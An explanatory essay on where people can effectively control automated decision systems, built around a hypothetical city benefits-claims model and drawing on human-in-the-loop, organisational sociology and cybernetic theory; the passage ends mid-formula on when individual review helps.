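# Where People Can Effectively Control Automated Decision Systems

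## The steps of an automated decision and where people can act on it

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people, together with its data, its rules and the staff who work around it. Public agencies use such systems to pay or stop benefits, ride-hailing companies use them to block drivers' accounts, and insurers use them to approve or refuse treatment. Some contain machine-learning models, which derive patterns from past cases, while others apply rules that officials wrote by hand. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines automated decision-making to include both processes that produce a decision directly and those that produce information on which a person bases one. A system can therefore qualify even when a person signs every result.

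People can act on an automated decision system long before and long after someone signs off on a decision. A control point is a step at which a person can change what the system does. The mistakes a person can prevent or correct differ greatly from one control point to another. We can count these differences in a hypothetical case.

### A city's benefit claims

A city receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, and 200 of them are improper, meaning the claimant has no right to the money. A model gives every claim a risk score and flags 500, of which 120 are improper and 380 are proper. The city automatically pays the 9,500 unflagged claims, of which 80 are improper and 9,420 are proper. A flag holds the payment until one of five caseworkers opens the file and either releases the money or refuses the claim. Each caseworker gets 100 files a month, about five per working day. Nobody at city hall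 knows all these numbers. Officials see only the 500 flags and the caseworkers' decisions, so they won't find the 80 improper claims the city paid unless someone checks the unflagged claims.

About three in four of the claims the model flags are proper. It wrongly flags only 4% of proper claims, but there are 9,800 of those, so the false alarms outnumber all the improper claims. The model still does well by one measure, since 24% of flagged claims are improper, compared with 2% of all claims.

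The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar system. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a model that scores new claimants' requests for early payment of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, and refers the risky ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. The department maintains that no automated decision-making takes place, because a human always decides. That is true of the requests the model refers, but the department approves others automatically.

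### Which errors each step can reach

Cobbe and colleagues break the process into twelve steps, from defining the problem to audit and disclosure. Nine control points matter for the city. Five come before the system produces its output on a given claim, and four come after.

| Control point | What someone decides there | The 380 wrongly flagged | The 80 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and rule | What counts as improper, and what a flag does | All | All |
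| Data | Which records the model uses | Those with a wrong or stale record | Those that a further record would expose |
| Building or buying | Which model, and what the contract lets the city change | Those a better model would clear | Those a better model would catch |
| Testing | Whether the model is fit to switch on | All, by refusing to launch | Some, by sending the model back for repair |
| Threshold | The score at which a flag begins | Fewer if it goes up | Fewer if it goes down |
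| Individual review | Release or refuse | All, one file at a time | None |
| Notice | What the claimant learns, and when | Those on hold or refused | None |
| Appeal | Whether a refusal stands | Those who appeal | None |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Whether the system keeps running, and in what form | Next month's | Next month's, if someone samples unflagged claims |

The choice of goal has the widest effect. A city that searches only for overpayment will not find the households it underpays, and neither the 380 nor the 80 reflects their losses. Officials also decide at this step what happens when a household is flagged. If payments continued while a caseworker checked, the 380 would have to answer questions but would not be left without money.

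The choice of data and the terms of purchase limit what people can fix later. Suppose the city matches claims against employers' payroll records by name and date of birth. Some of the 380 will be people who have the same name and date of birth as someone with a job. A purchase contract can prevent the city from fixing such errors at all. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it.

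Testing is the last chance to stop a poor model before it affects claimants, but test results can overstate how well a model will work in practice. The British campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained DWP figures on another model, which picks Housing Benefit claims for review. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two of every three high-risk cases in the pilot involved a wrong payment, compared with one in three after three years of live use.

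The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent human correction as a sign of faulty design, and advises against putting such a system into production until someone has dealt with the risk. The city's caseworkers have to correct 76% of flags. Read literally, this strict standard would rule out almost any search for something rare. It is a stronger argument against the hold than against the flag, because being wrong three times in four is acceptable for a list of files worth opening but not for stopping someone's rent money.

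Raising the threshold reduces the number of people wrongly flagged but increases the number of improper claims missed, and lowering it does the opposite. Suppose a higher setting halves the flags to 250, of which 80 are for improper claims. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 380 to 170, and the number of improper claims missed rises from 80 to 120. Now suppose a lower setting doubles the flags to 1,000, of which 150 are for improper claims. The city misses only 50 improper claims, but it puts 850 people with good claims on hold and doubles every caseworker's load. Which setting is better depends on how many held payments the city will accept to stop one improper payment, and a person has to decide that because it can't be derived from the model.

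Most people picture human control as the review of individual cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because the reviewer can still step in before an output takes effect. That is right for the 380, but review doesn't help the 80 because no caseworker opens those files. The DWP partly addresses this problem by mixing control cases in with the risky requests. It doesn't tell reviewers the risk rating or that a model made the referral. Withholding the rating also leaves less room for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. If the city added 50 random unflagged claims a month to the review pile, a caseworker would see a missed improper claim once every two or three months.

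Suppose the caseworkers release 330 of the 380 and wrongly refuse the other 50. Those 50 people can appeal, but appeals won't catch mistaken payments because nobody appeals against being paid. People who are refused also need a good notice to be able to appeal. A letter that names the payroll record gives them much more to dispute than one that mentions only "a discrepancy".

Monitoring affects decisions in future months. The EDPS recommends sampling decision logs, including both positive and negative outcomes, and gives 10% as an example rate. For the city, 10% of unflagged claims is 950 files, nearly double the caseworkers' present load, and reviewing them would find about eight of the 80 missed claims. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch missed claims but a much better way to estimate their number, because eight finds in 950 files imply a total of roughly 80 a month, which nobody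 could have worked out from the flags.

Organisations still have to decide what to do about such findings. The DWP's analysis for 2024–25 showed that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although reviewers then rejected the two groups' referred requests at equivalent rates. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the model also over-referred claimants aged 45 and above, who were therefore more likely to have to find extra evidence. The department decided to keep using the model while retraining it. For more serious faults, the EDPS wants operators to have "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal.

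### Control, contestation and responsibility

Control is the ability to notice that a result is wrong and to change it. Contestation is a challenge to a decision, or to the system behind it, by the people it affects or their representatives. The responsible person or body must answer for a result and may bear its consequences. Discussions of "human oversight" tend to treat control, contestation and responsibility as the same thing, but in an ordinary office they can be separate.

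A model flags a cleaner's claim because she shares a name and birthday with a warehouse worker. The caseworker sees undeclared income on his screen, refuses the claim and signs the letter. The cleaner knows she has never worked in a warehouse and can contest the decision by appealing. The caseworker is responsible for the refusal, and his manager will expect him to explain it if a newspaper calls. An analyst in the data team has control over this kind of error, because she maintains the matching rule, sees a monthly count of disputed matches and could tighten the rule in an afternoon. Even if the cleaner wins her appeal, her payment may be put on hold again next month, because the appeal changes her result but not the rule. If the monthly report stops including the count of disputed matches, nobody has control, because the analyst no longer has a way to notice the errors and the cleaner can't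 change the rule that causes them.

### In, on and over the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where human responses become training data. Writers on decision systems commonly distinguish three positions. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and steps in when needed, and a person over the loop sets goals and judges overall performance. The city's five caseworkers are in the loop because they must sign each refusal. They would be on the loop if the software refused every flagged claim after ten days unless a caseworker objected. The head of benefits, who sets the threshold and reads the monthly figures, is over the loop. Nobody is in the loop for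 the 9,500 unflagged claims.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that people should use the "human in the loop" metaphor far more sparingly. They argue that a human can sit in a real loop in a robot, because information runs from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the moving parts. A deployed decision system takes in records from many places and issues a decision, which does not routinely flow back to where the records came from. The phrase then suggests safety without specifying what the human can see or do. This objection is fair for a single claim but weaker for the system as a whole, because the city could build a return path by sending appeal results and sample findings to the data team. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, model oversight as a control loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.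 One has to check whether a given office has such a loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" and defines them by a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. This role is constitutive, and the person works as a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent, modify or override them. This role is corrective, and the person works as a switch. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between systems that act once a human approves and systems that act unless a human vetoes in time, which an influential scale of automation places next to each other. If all five of the city's caseworkers were ill for a month, the city would refuse nobody if each refusal needed a signature, but it would refuse all 500 flagged claims, including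 the 380 good ones, if silence counted as consent.

The answer also depends on which decision you ask about. If the caseworkers are ill, 500 payments stay on hold, because the software imposes the hold on its own. A caseworker is therefore a gate for the refusal but only a switch for the hold. The hold may matter more than the refusal to a claimant whose rent is due on Friday.

Corrective roles also differ in timing. A caseworker who can release a held payment today acts synchronously and can still change that claimant's result. An auditor who reads last month's files acts asynchronously, and a manager who sets a threshold in advance and revises it later acts in anticipation. The auditor and the manager affect only future decisions, and their roles cover most of what people mean by "over the loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the scheme to tutors who review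 records of students' chats with an AI and give feedback on its answers. Their corrections are asynchronous because they come after the chat.

None of these positions guarantees effective oversight. A caseworker who clicks "refuse" on every flagged case is not overseeing the decisions, even though each refusal requires that click. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect people better than one who must approve every decision but does so perfunctorily. This matters for interpreting the European laws that require human involvement.

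### What the person needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They hold that a person is effective at oversight if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

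A person has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which are controls that only seem to work. In the city, for example, a caseworker releases the cleaner's payment, but the overnight payroll match puts the hold back.

Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help. The caseworker who reads "undeclared income" but cannot open the payroll record lacks this knowledge. Gaube and colleagues divide this condition into three requirements. The information has to be available, and the person has to detect it and interpret it correctly. A caseworker may never see a payroll record on the fourth tab of a crowded screen, even though it is available.

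Self-control means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and carry it out. Tedium and exhaustion undermine it. Five files a day should not exhaust anyone, but if the model runs once a month and management wants all 500 flags settled in two days, each caseworker has 50 files a day and less than ten minutes for each. By the second afternoon, even the most conscientious caseworker is no longer reading the files properly.

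A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests due weight. A caseworker whose performance review counts refusals has a reason to want something else. Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may let a bad output stand if they must file a report after each override and doubt they could justify it.

An office can fail to meet several of the four conditions at once. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to override it. The EDPS describes excessive workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and local managers who discouraged or prohibited overrides. The managers' bans fit more easily into the EDPS's version of the four conditions, which replaces self-control with "agency"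 and so shifts attention from the reviewer's state of mind to what the employer permits.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Moral responsibility is narrower than having to answer for a result. The caseworker who signed the cleaner's refusal must answer for it, but he lacked the knowledge he would need to be morally responsible for the mistake.

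The city can meet all four conditions for all five caseworkers and still pay 80 improper claims a month, because the caseworkers never see those claims. Gaube and colleagues therefore spread oversight over at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who can retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the city, these would be the caseworkers, the data team and a compliance officer. The data team's analyst needs the four conditions too: authority over the matching rule, figures on appeals and sampled claims, enough time to study them, and a manager who does not count every released payment as a loss.

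## Sociological theory: how organisations move discretion and blame

The city gives its caseworkers their screens, deadlines, targets and permission to release payments. Sociologists of organisations start from this dependence. They hold that control lies less with the individual caseworker than with roles (who may do what), routines (how staff normally handle a case) and incentives (what earns them praise or trouble). If they are right, the city could replace all five caseworkers and still refuse much the same claims.

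### From the front desk to the design team

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as welfare workers and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Because written rules don't cover every case and there is never enough time, they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". If a council votes for a generous benefit, for example, what claimants receive depends on how an overworked office administers it.

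*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows this discretion through the computerisation of two Dutch public services. Officials at the student grants department once judged applicants individually, sometimes badly. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Girls could get less than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals, a stage that Bovens and Zouridis call screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Later, applicants began to enter their own data. The agency was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and manage the system or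 answer questions and objections about it.

Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing. After that, cameras and computers issued fixed fines, and a missing sign no longer made a difference. The first penalty notices didn't give the collection agency's telephone number. This came close to what the writer Dan Davies calls an accountability sink, an arrangement in which nobody can both hear a complaint and change the decision.

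Discretion in these agencies moved to the designers, lawyers and IT staff who decide what a vague term means and which records to link. For example, the designers of the student finance system turned the law's rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. A designer's choice also affects far more people than a caseworker's. A caseworker in the city who treats a shared name and birthday as proof that a claimant has a job can harm only people in the 100 files they handle each month, while an analyst who writes the same assumption into the matching rule applies it to all 10,000 claims.

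Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of cases under if-then rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way.

### The moral crumple zone

When discretion moves to the designers, the blame can stay with frontline workers. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses two accidents to develop this idea. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

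On 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while clearing a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators had many alarms but no direct reading of the water level, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

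The operators could turn the pumps on and off, but they couldn't see what this did to the reactor. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". The pipe had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

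Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so control passed to the pilots, in a mode in which the computer no longer prevents a stall (a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). One pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Another tried to take over, but neither could feel the other's inputs through the controls. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated the angle reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

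French investigators listed the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish traces part of the problem to certification, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

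Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer rather than its operators. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they were visibly at the controls, like the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

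We can't tell from two well-known accidents how often this happens, and Elish studied public perceptions, mostly American, rather than legal liability. Courts sometimes hold the organisation responsible. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people. The conviction, which carried a €225,000 fine, came more than twelve years after the crash. Wrongful benefit refusals tend to come to light slowly, so the city's caseworkers may be less exposed to this kind of blame than pilots are.

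### Telling a decision-maker from a rubber stamp

An employer can also put a person into a process mainly so that someone can take responsibility. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls systems "quasi-automation" when people only rubber-stamp decisions that are otherwise fully automated. One of his cases is a police officer who searches airline passengers flagged by an algorithm. Wagner thinks the officer is highly unlikely to ignore a flag, partly because the police use the searches to test and calibrate the system. Yet the officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while the software's developers are not.

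Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The last column of the table applies them to the city, with a few details added to the example.

| Criterion | What suggests a rubber stamp | The city's caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Too little for the task | Five files a day, which is enough |
| Qualification | Little relevant training | They know benefit law but not data matching |
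| Liability | Heavy personal liability if the system fails | Each signs their own refusals |
| Support | Little help with demanding or disturbing work | One manager, who counts refusals |
| Adaptation | The person has to fit the software | They must choose a reason from a fixed list |
| Information | Relevant records are missing | They see "undeclared income" but no payroll record |
| Agency | The person cannot change the result, or rarely does | They release at least 330 of 500 flagged claims |

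The caseworkers do well on time and agency and badly on information. Wagner gives no cut-offs and no rule for combining the results, so the criteria work better as a list of things to inspect than as a test that an office passes or fails. Some of them also mislead when taken alone. Heavy liability doesn't show that control is missing, since surgeons carry it and have real control. A low rate of disagreement is a bad sign only if the system is often wrong. If the city's caseworkers agreed with 95% of flags, they would refuse 475 claims, at least 355 of them proper. A reviewer who agreed with 95% of the flags from a far more accurate model might be doing excellent work.

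Wagner proposes matching liability to agency, so that people with little power over a result don't carry most of the legal risk. He points to the "just culture" in EU aviation rules, which protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience but does not excuse gross negligence. He also wants the rules for fully automated decisions to cover quasi-automated ones, because otherwise a company can escape those rules by adding a person who has no real say in the decision. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) still ask what options, data and time people in these roles get, and how much liability they carry.

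### The organisation in the loop

A caseworker who met all of Wagner's criteria would still work in an office that has other work to do. Büchner, Dosdall and Constantiou (2024) argue in *The Organization in the Loop* that the organisation is also in the loop, because it decides which of its goals an algorithm serves, which department uses it and what happens when goals compete for the same staff. Their chapter in *Algorithmic Regimes* (edited by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues) compares the German police with a German university hospital.

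German police forces use software that flags areas where another burglary is likely, on the theory that professional burglars return to places where they have succeeded. Uniformed officers are supposed to patrol those areas, but they also answer emergency calls, which usually come first, so they often fail to follow up the forecasts. Prevention also has less prestige than catching offenders, and nobody can easily prove that a patrol stopped a burglary. The software also adds work, because its forecasts depend on officers documenting each burglary in detail, and they get no extra time for it.

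In the hospital, software suggests billing codes for diagnoses and treatments, partly to increase the hospital's income. A separate coding department uses it, away from the wards. Büchner and colleagues argue that the software would probably influence doctors' treatment decisions more if it were used on the ward. The hospital has therefore limited the software's influence through its division of labour, without changing the software or asking any doctor to resist it.

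The police evidence comes from a reinterpretation of published studies, and the hospital evidence comes from twelve months of fieldwork at one site. Neither measures how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the organisation and how much from the people or the software, but both show how an organisation can weaken an algorithm's influence even when nobody formally overrides it.

### Does discretion survive at the front?

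These findings suggest that automation moves only some discretion from the front line to designers. German officers still influence the forecasts when they record burglaries, because the software relies on whether a burglary looks professional. Staff in the hospital's intensive care unit learn which of the constant alarms need a response. Even the automated Dutch grants agency kept a few officials with discretion in its objections department. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, finds that discretion has many sides. Researchers disagree partly because they examine different ones. For example, a worker may lose the power to set the amount of a grant but still decide what goes into the record.

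The strong version of the claim therefore does not hold outside the decision factories that Bovens and Zouridis were writing about. The broader sociological claim holds up better, because the officers ignored the forecasts when their job put emergencies first, not out of personal conviction. In the Polish job centres, by contrast, managers pressed staff not to override the algorithm, which strengthened its influence.

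The discretion that officials keep isn't always useful. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson on officials who used expert systems, programs that apply legal rules. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of a decision and the officials relied on it too heavily.

### Who deserves the blame

Philosophers can object that these accounts describe who gets blamed but don't establish who deserves it. An MIT Technology Review article on Elish's work separates the two questions and presents her research on who gets the blame as a way to help answer who should. The objection is strong because Elish calls the blame "misattributed", and a description of newspaper coverage can't justify that word without a moral premise, roughly that blame should follow control.

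Her two accidents look different once we add that premise. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed. The Air France pilots, by Elish's own account, had enough information to react, although the system's design and their limited experience of manual flying made the right reaction much harder. The pilots may deserve some of the blame they received, and the operators less. Sociology can't determine how much, but it gives investigators a reason to look beyond the last person who touched the controls. It also matters to the people harmed, who may not use their legal rights if they believe they were at fault.

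### Control in the benefits office

In the city, this approach places most of the control with the analyst who maintains the matching rule, the head of benefits who sets the threshold, and the manager who counts refusals. It also explains that nobody finds the 80 improper claims among the unflagged ones because opening those files is nobody's job. Responsibility for the cleaner's wrongful refusal should then fall mainly on the people who chose the rule and withheld the payroll record and only slightly on the caseworker who signed the letter.

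The cleaner's appeal can improve the matching rule only if someone is responsible for reporting the result to the analyst. Bovens and Zouridis would also let claimants challenge the system's design. They propose publishing the decision trees, adding hardship clauses for cases the rules don't fit, and setting up panels of citizens to help refine the system. These proposals are sensible, but the theory explains how an office processes complaints much better than how claimants come to recognise a shared problem and force the office to act.

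The approach makes a testable prediction. Suppose many similar benefit offices each wrongly refuse 50 people a month. In one randomly chosen group, managers stop rewarding refusals and give caseworkers twice as long per file, but leave the software unchanged. In a second group, caseworkers get a clearer screen showing the same records, while their targets and time per file stay the same. If control depends mainly on roles, routines and incentives, wrongful refusals should fall further in the first group. If they stayed near 50 a month per office in the first group and fell to 20 in the second, the theory would be wrong about this kind of work.

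## Cybernetic theory: what a controller must be able to see and do

Even a caseworker with plenty of time and no refusal target can't correct a false payroll match without seeing it and having some way to change it. Limits like this are the subject of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948, from the Greek word for a steersman. Cyberneticians describe thermostats, animals and offices in the same terms: what the controller can detect, what it can do in response and how long that takes.

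### The feedback loop

A thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. Someone sets a goal of 20°C. A sensor reads 17°C, the device compares the two figures, and the boiler comes on. After a delay the room warms up, and the sensor takes a new reading. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which applies cybernetics to AI agents, write the correction as

u = K(r − y)

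where r is the goal, y is the measured result and K is how strongly the controller reacts to the gap. A system that acts without measuring its results is an open loop, which can't correct itself. The city runs an open loop for its 9,500 unflagged claims, because it pays them and never checks whether it should have.

A control loop can fail even when its sensor works. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system detected the fire and sent the message "fire" without the exact location. An employee on his third day in the job phoned a guard, who faced a six-minute climb and went up to the attic of the building next door. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

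Delay can also make a controller overreact. Suppose the head of benefits wants 500 flags a month, and in January a change in the claims raises the number to 700. His figures arrive two months late. In March he reads January's figure and raises the threshold enough to remove 200 flags. In April he reads February's figure, which is also 700, and removes another 200, so the number falls to 300. In June and July he reads the low figures for April and May and adds 200 flags back each month. The number keeps swinging between 300 and 700, although the claims haven't changed since January. If he corrected only half the gap each time (K = ½ instead of 1), the swings would die out.

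Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, distinguish control that reacts to errors from control that reacts to their causes. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes its body produce more heat. Nerves in its skin can detect cold air and start the same response before the blood cools. Control that reacts to errors can never remove all of them, because an error has to occur first. Appeals are this kind of control, since the cleaner has to lose her payment before she can appeal. Checking the payroll match before the hold would act on the cause. The city still needs appeals, because they can reveal causes that nobody thought to check.

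### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out the best-known law of cybernetics in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of states that an observer can tell apart. It is often convenient to measure it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number: 2 states are 1 bit, 4 are 2 bits and 64 are 6 bits. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, give the law in this logarithmic form:

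V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

Ashby derived the law from a game played on a table of outcomes. The first player picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The second player picks a column, which stands for a response, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. The law assumes that the second player sees the row before choosing, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so one response never turns two different disturbances into the same result.

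Suppose claims can go wrong in 64 ways, and a reviewer can only approve or reject. The errors have 6 bits of variety and the reviewer has 1, so at least 5 bits remain, or 32 distinguishable outcomes. In the table, the correct result appears at most once in each of the "approve" and "reject" columns, so the reviewer can correct at most two of the 64 kinds of error. With eight responses, at least eight outcomes would remain. Correcting every kind of error would take 64 responses.

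Extra responses are useless if the reviewer can't tell the errors apart. Ashby held that the information reaching a regulator limits how much it can regulate. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) later connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction channel can remove. If a caseworker has 64 remedies but sees only one of four reason codes on the screen, the caseworker receives only 2 bits of information, so at least 16 outcomes remain.

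The second assumption often fails in a benefits office. Rejection turns all 64 kinds of error into the same outcome, no payment, so by the formula's measure a city that refused everyone would have perfect control. The law limits how predictable the results can be, but a predictable result can be a bad one. Many errors also share a remedy. If four remedies cover all 64 kinds, a reviewer needs only those four responses. Counting the options on a caseworker's screen is therefore useful only after grouping the errors by the remedy they need. The cleaner needs someone to correct the match between her and the warehouse worker, and neither "release" nor "refuse" does that.

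### What a controller could do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is broader than noticing and changing a wrong result. It distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. For example, the Swiss air force had fighter jets in 2014 but flew only during office hours, so it had to call on the French and Italians when an incident happened outside those hours.

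Chin and colleagues hold that effective variety has to match the disturbances. An adviser in a Polish job centre was formally allowed to override the algorithm's category, but one whose manager banned overrides had only one possible response, and therefore zero bits of variety. The distinction between formal and effective variety is useful only if someone measures effective variety in advance, for example by counting last year's overrides. If an investigator infers it from the failure instead, no case can ever contradict the law of requisite variety.

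Giving staff more freedom also has a drawback. Chin and colleagues argue that an organisation often can't maximise both its members' variety and their alignment with its goals. The Dutch official who refused grants to students with cars had plenty of variety but used it badly.

### Does a good controller need a model?

A controller with enough responses still has to choose the right one. Conant and Ashby's paper is famous for its title's claim that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. If this is true, nobody can control the city's benefit system well without a working model of it.

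The proof measures success by the entropy of outcomes, which is low when outcomes are predictable and zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator has made entropy as low as possible, but in one state of the system it varies between responses that lead to different outcomes. It could then lower entropy further by favouring whichever outcome is already more common, which contradicts the assumption that entropy was as low as possible. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can keep just one of them without changing the outcome. The result is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

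Even the rule "refuse every claim" counts as a model in this sense. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists this weak notion of a model among the limitations of Conant and Ashby's theorem, along with a measure of success that can reward trivial but predictable outcomes. Conant and Ashby accept that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) explains that they show the best noise-free regulator acts as if it had first worked out the state of the system, but not that it does so internally. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a replacement theorem under which every good regulator has a model, but the model can be trivial and depends partly on the observer's interpretation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the original theorem's premises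 are unlikely to hold in real settings.

Chin and colleagues still cite the theorem to show that a decision-maker needs a good model of what they are trying to change. This is sensible advice, but it needs support from something other than the theorem. For example, a caseworker who doesn't know about the overnight payroll match will release the cleaner's payment and believe the problem is solved.

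### Alarm channels and accountability sinks

The British management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's ideas to whole organisations in books such as *Brain of the Firm* (1972). His viable system model names five functions that an organisation needs to survive in changing surroundings. In the city, the caseworkers and the payment software carry out the first, operations. Coordination stops two teams from demanding the same papers from the same household. Day-to-day management allocates staff and spot-checks their work. The fourth function is monitoring the outside world, which might show that more claimants now have several employers at once, making payroll records harder to match. Policy sets the organisation's purpose and settles conflicts between present and future needs. Each operating unit has the same five functions on a smaller scale.

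Information is condensed as it moves up such an organisation. The city's 10,000 claims become a monthly page of totals, and then one line in a report to the council. Managers need these summaries, but the cleaner's repeated false match disappears in the first total. Beer therefore included an alarm channel, which he called "algedonic" after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It takes an urgent signal past the usual layers of management to someone who can act. In the early 1970s he helped Chile's government design a network for nationalised factories, in which a factory had a set time to correct an abnormal figure before the alert went up a level. The 1973 military coup ended the project before anyone could find out how well it worked.

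The city could send a case directly to the head of benefits whenever the same disputed match stops a household's payment twice. These alerts would have to be rare, because he would soon ignore them if he got 200 a day.

Dan Davies draws on Beer in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to explain accountability sinks. In 1999, airline staff at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam killed 440 squirrels in a shredder because the shipment lacked the right papers. The staff were following instructions they could not change. An accountability sink breaks a feedback loop by cutting the connection between the sensor and the action. The cleaner can phone a helpline, but if its staff can only read her letter back to her, her complaint changes nothing. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

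Some accountability sinks serve a purpose. Denying clerks the power to waive a rule, for example, keeps them from taking bribes to waive it. This becomes a problem when nobody else can waive the rule either. Beer's model helps investigators look for such gaps, but it is hard to test because almost any failure can be described afterwards as a missing function.

### When individual review helps

A reviewer can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a share e of the outputs under review is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share s of the wrong ones and spoils a share f of the right ones. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is e(1 − s) for the errors that remain plus (1 − e)f for the new ones. Review therefore lowers total errors only if

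e·s > (1 − e)·f

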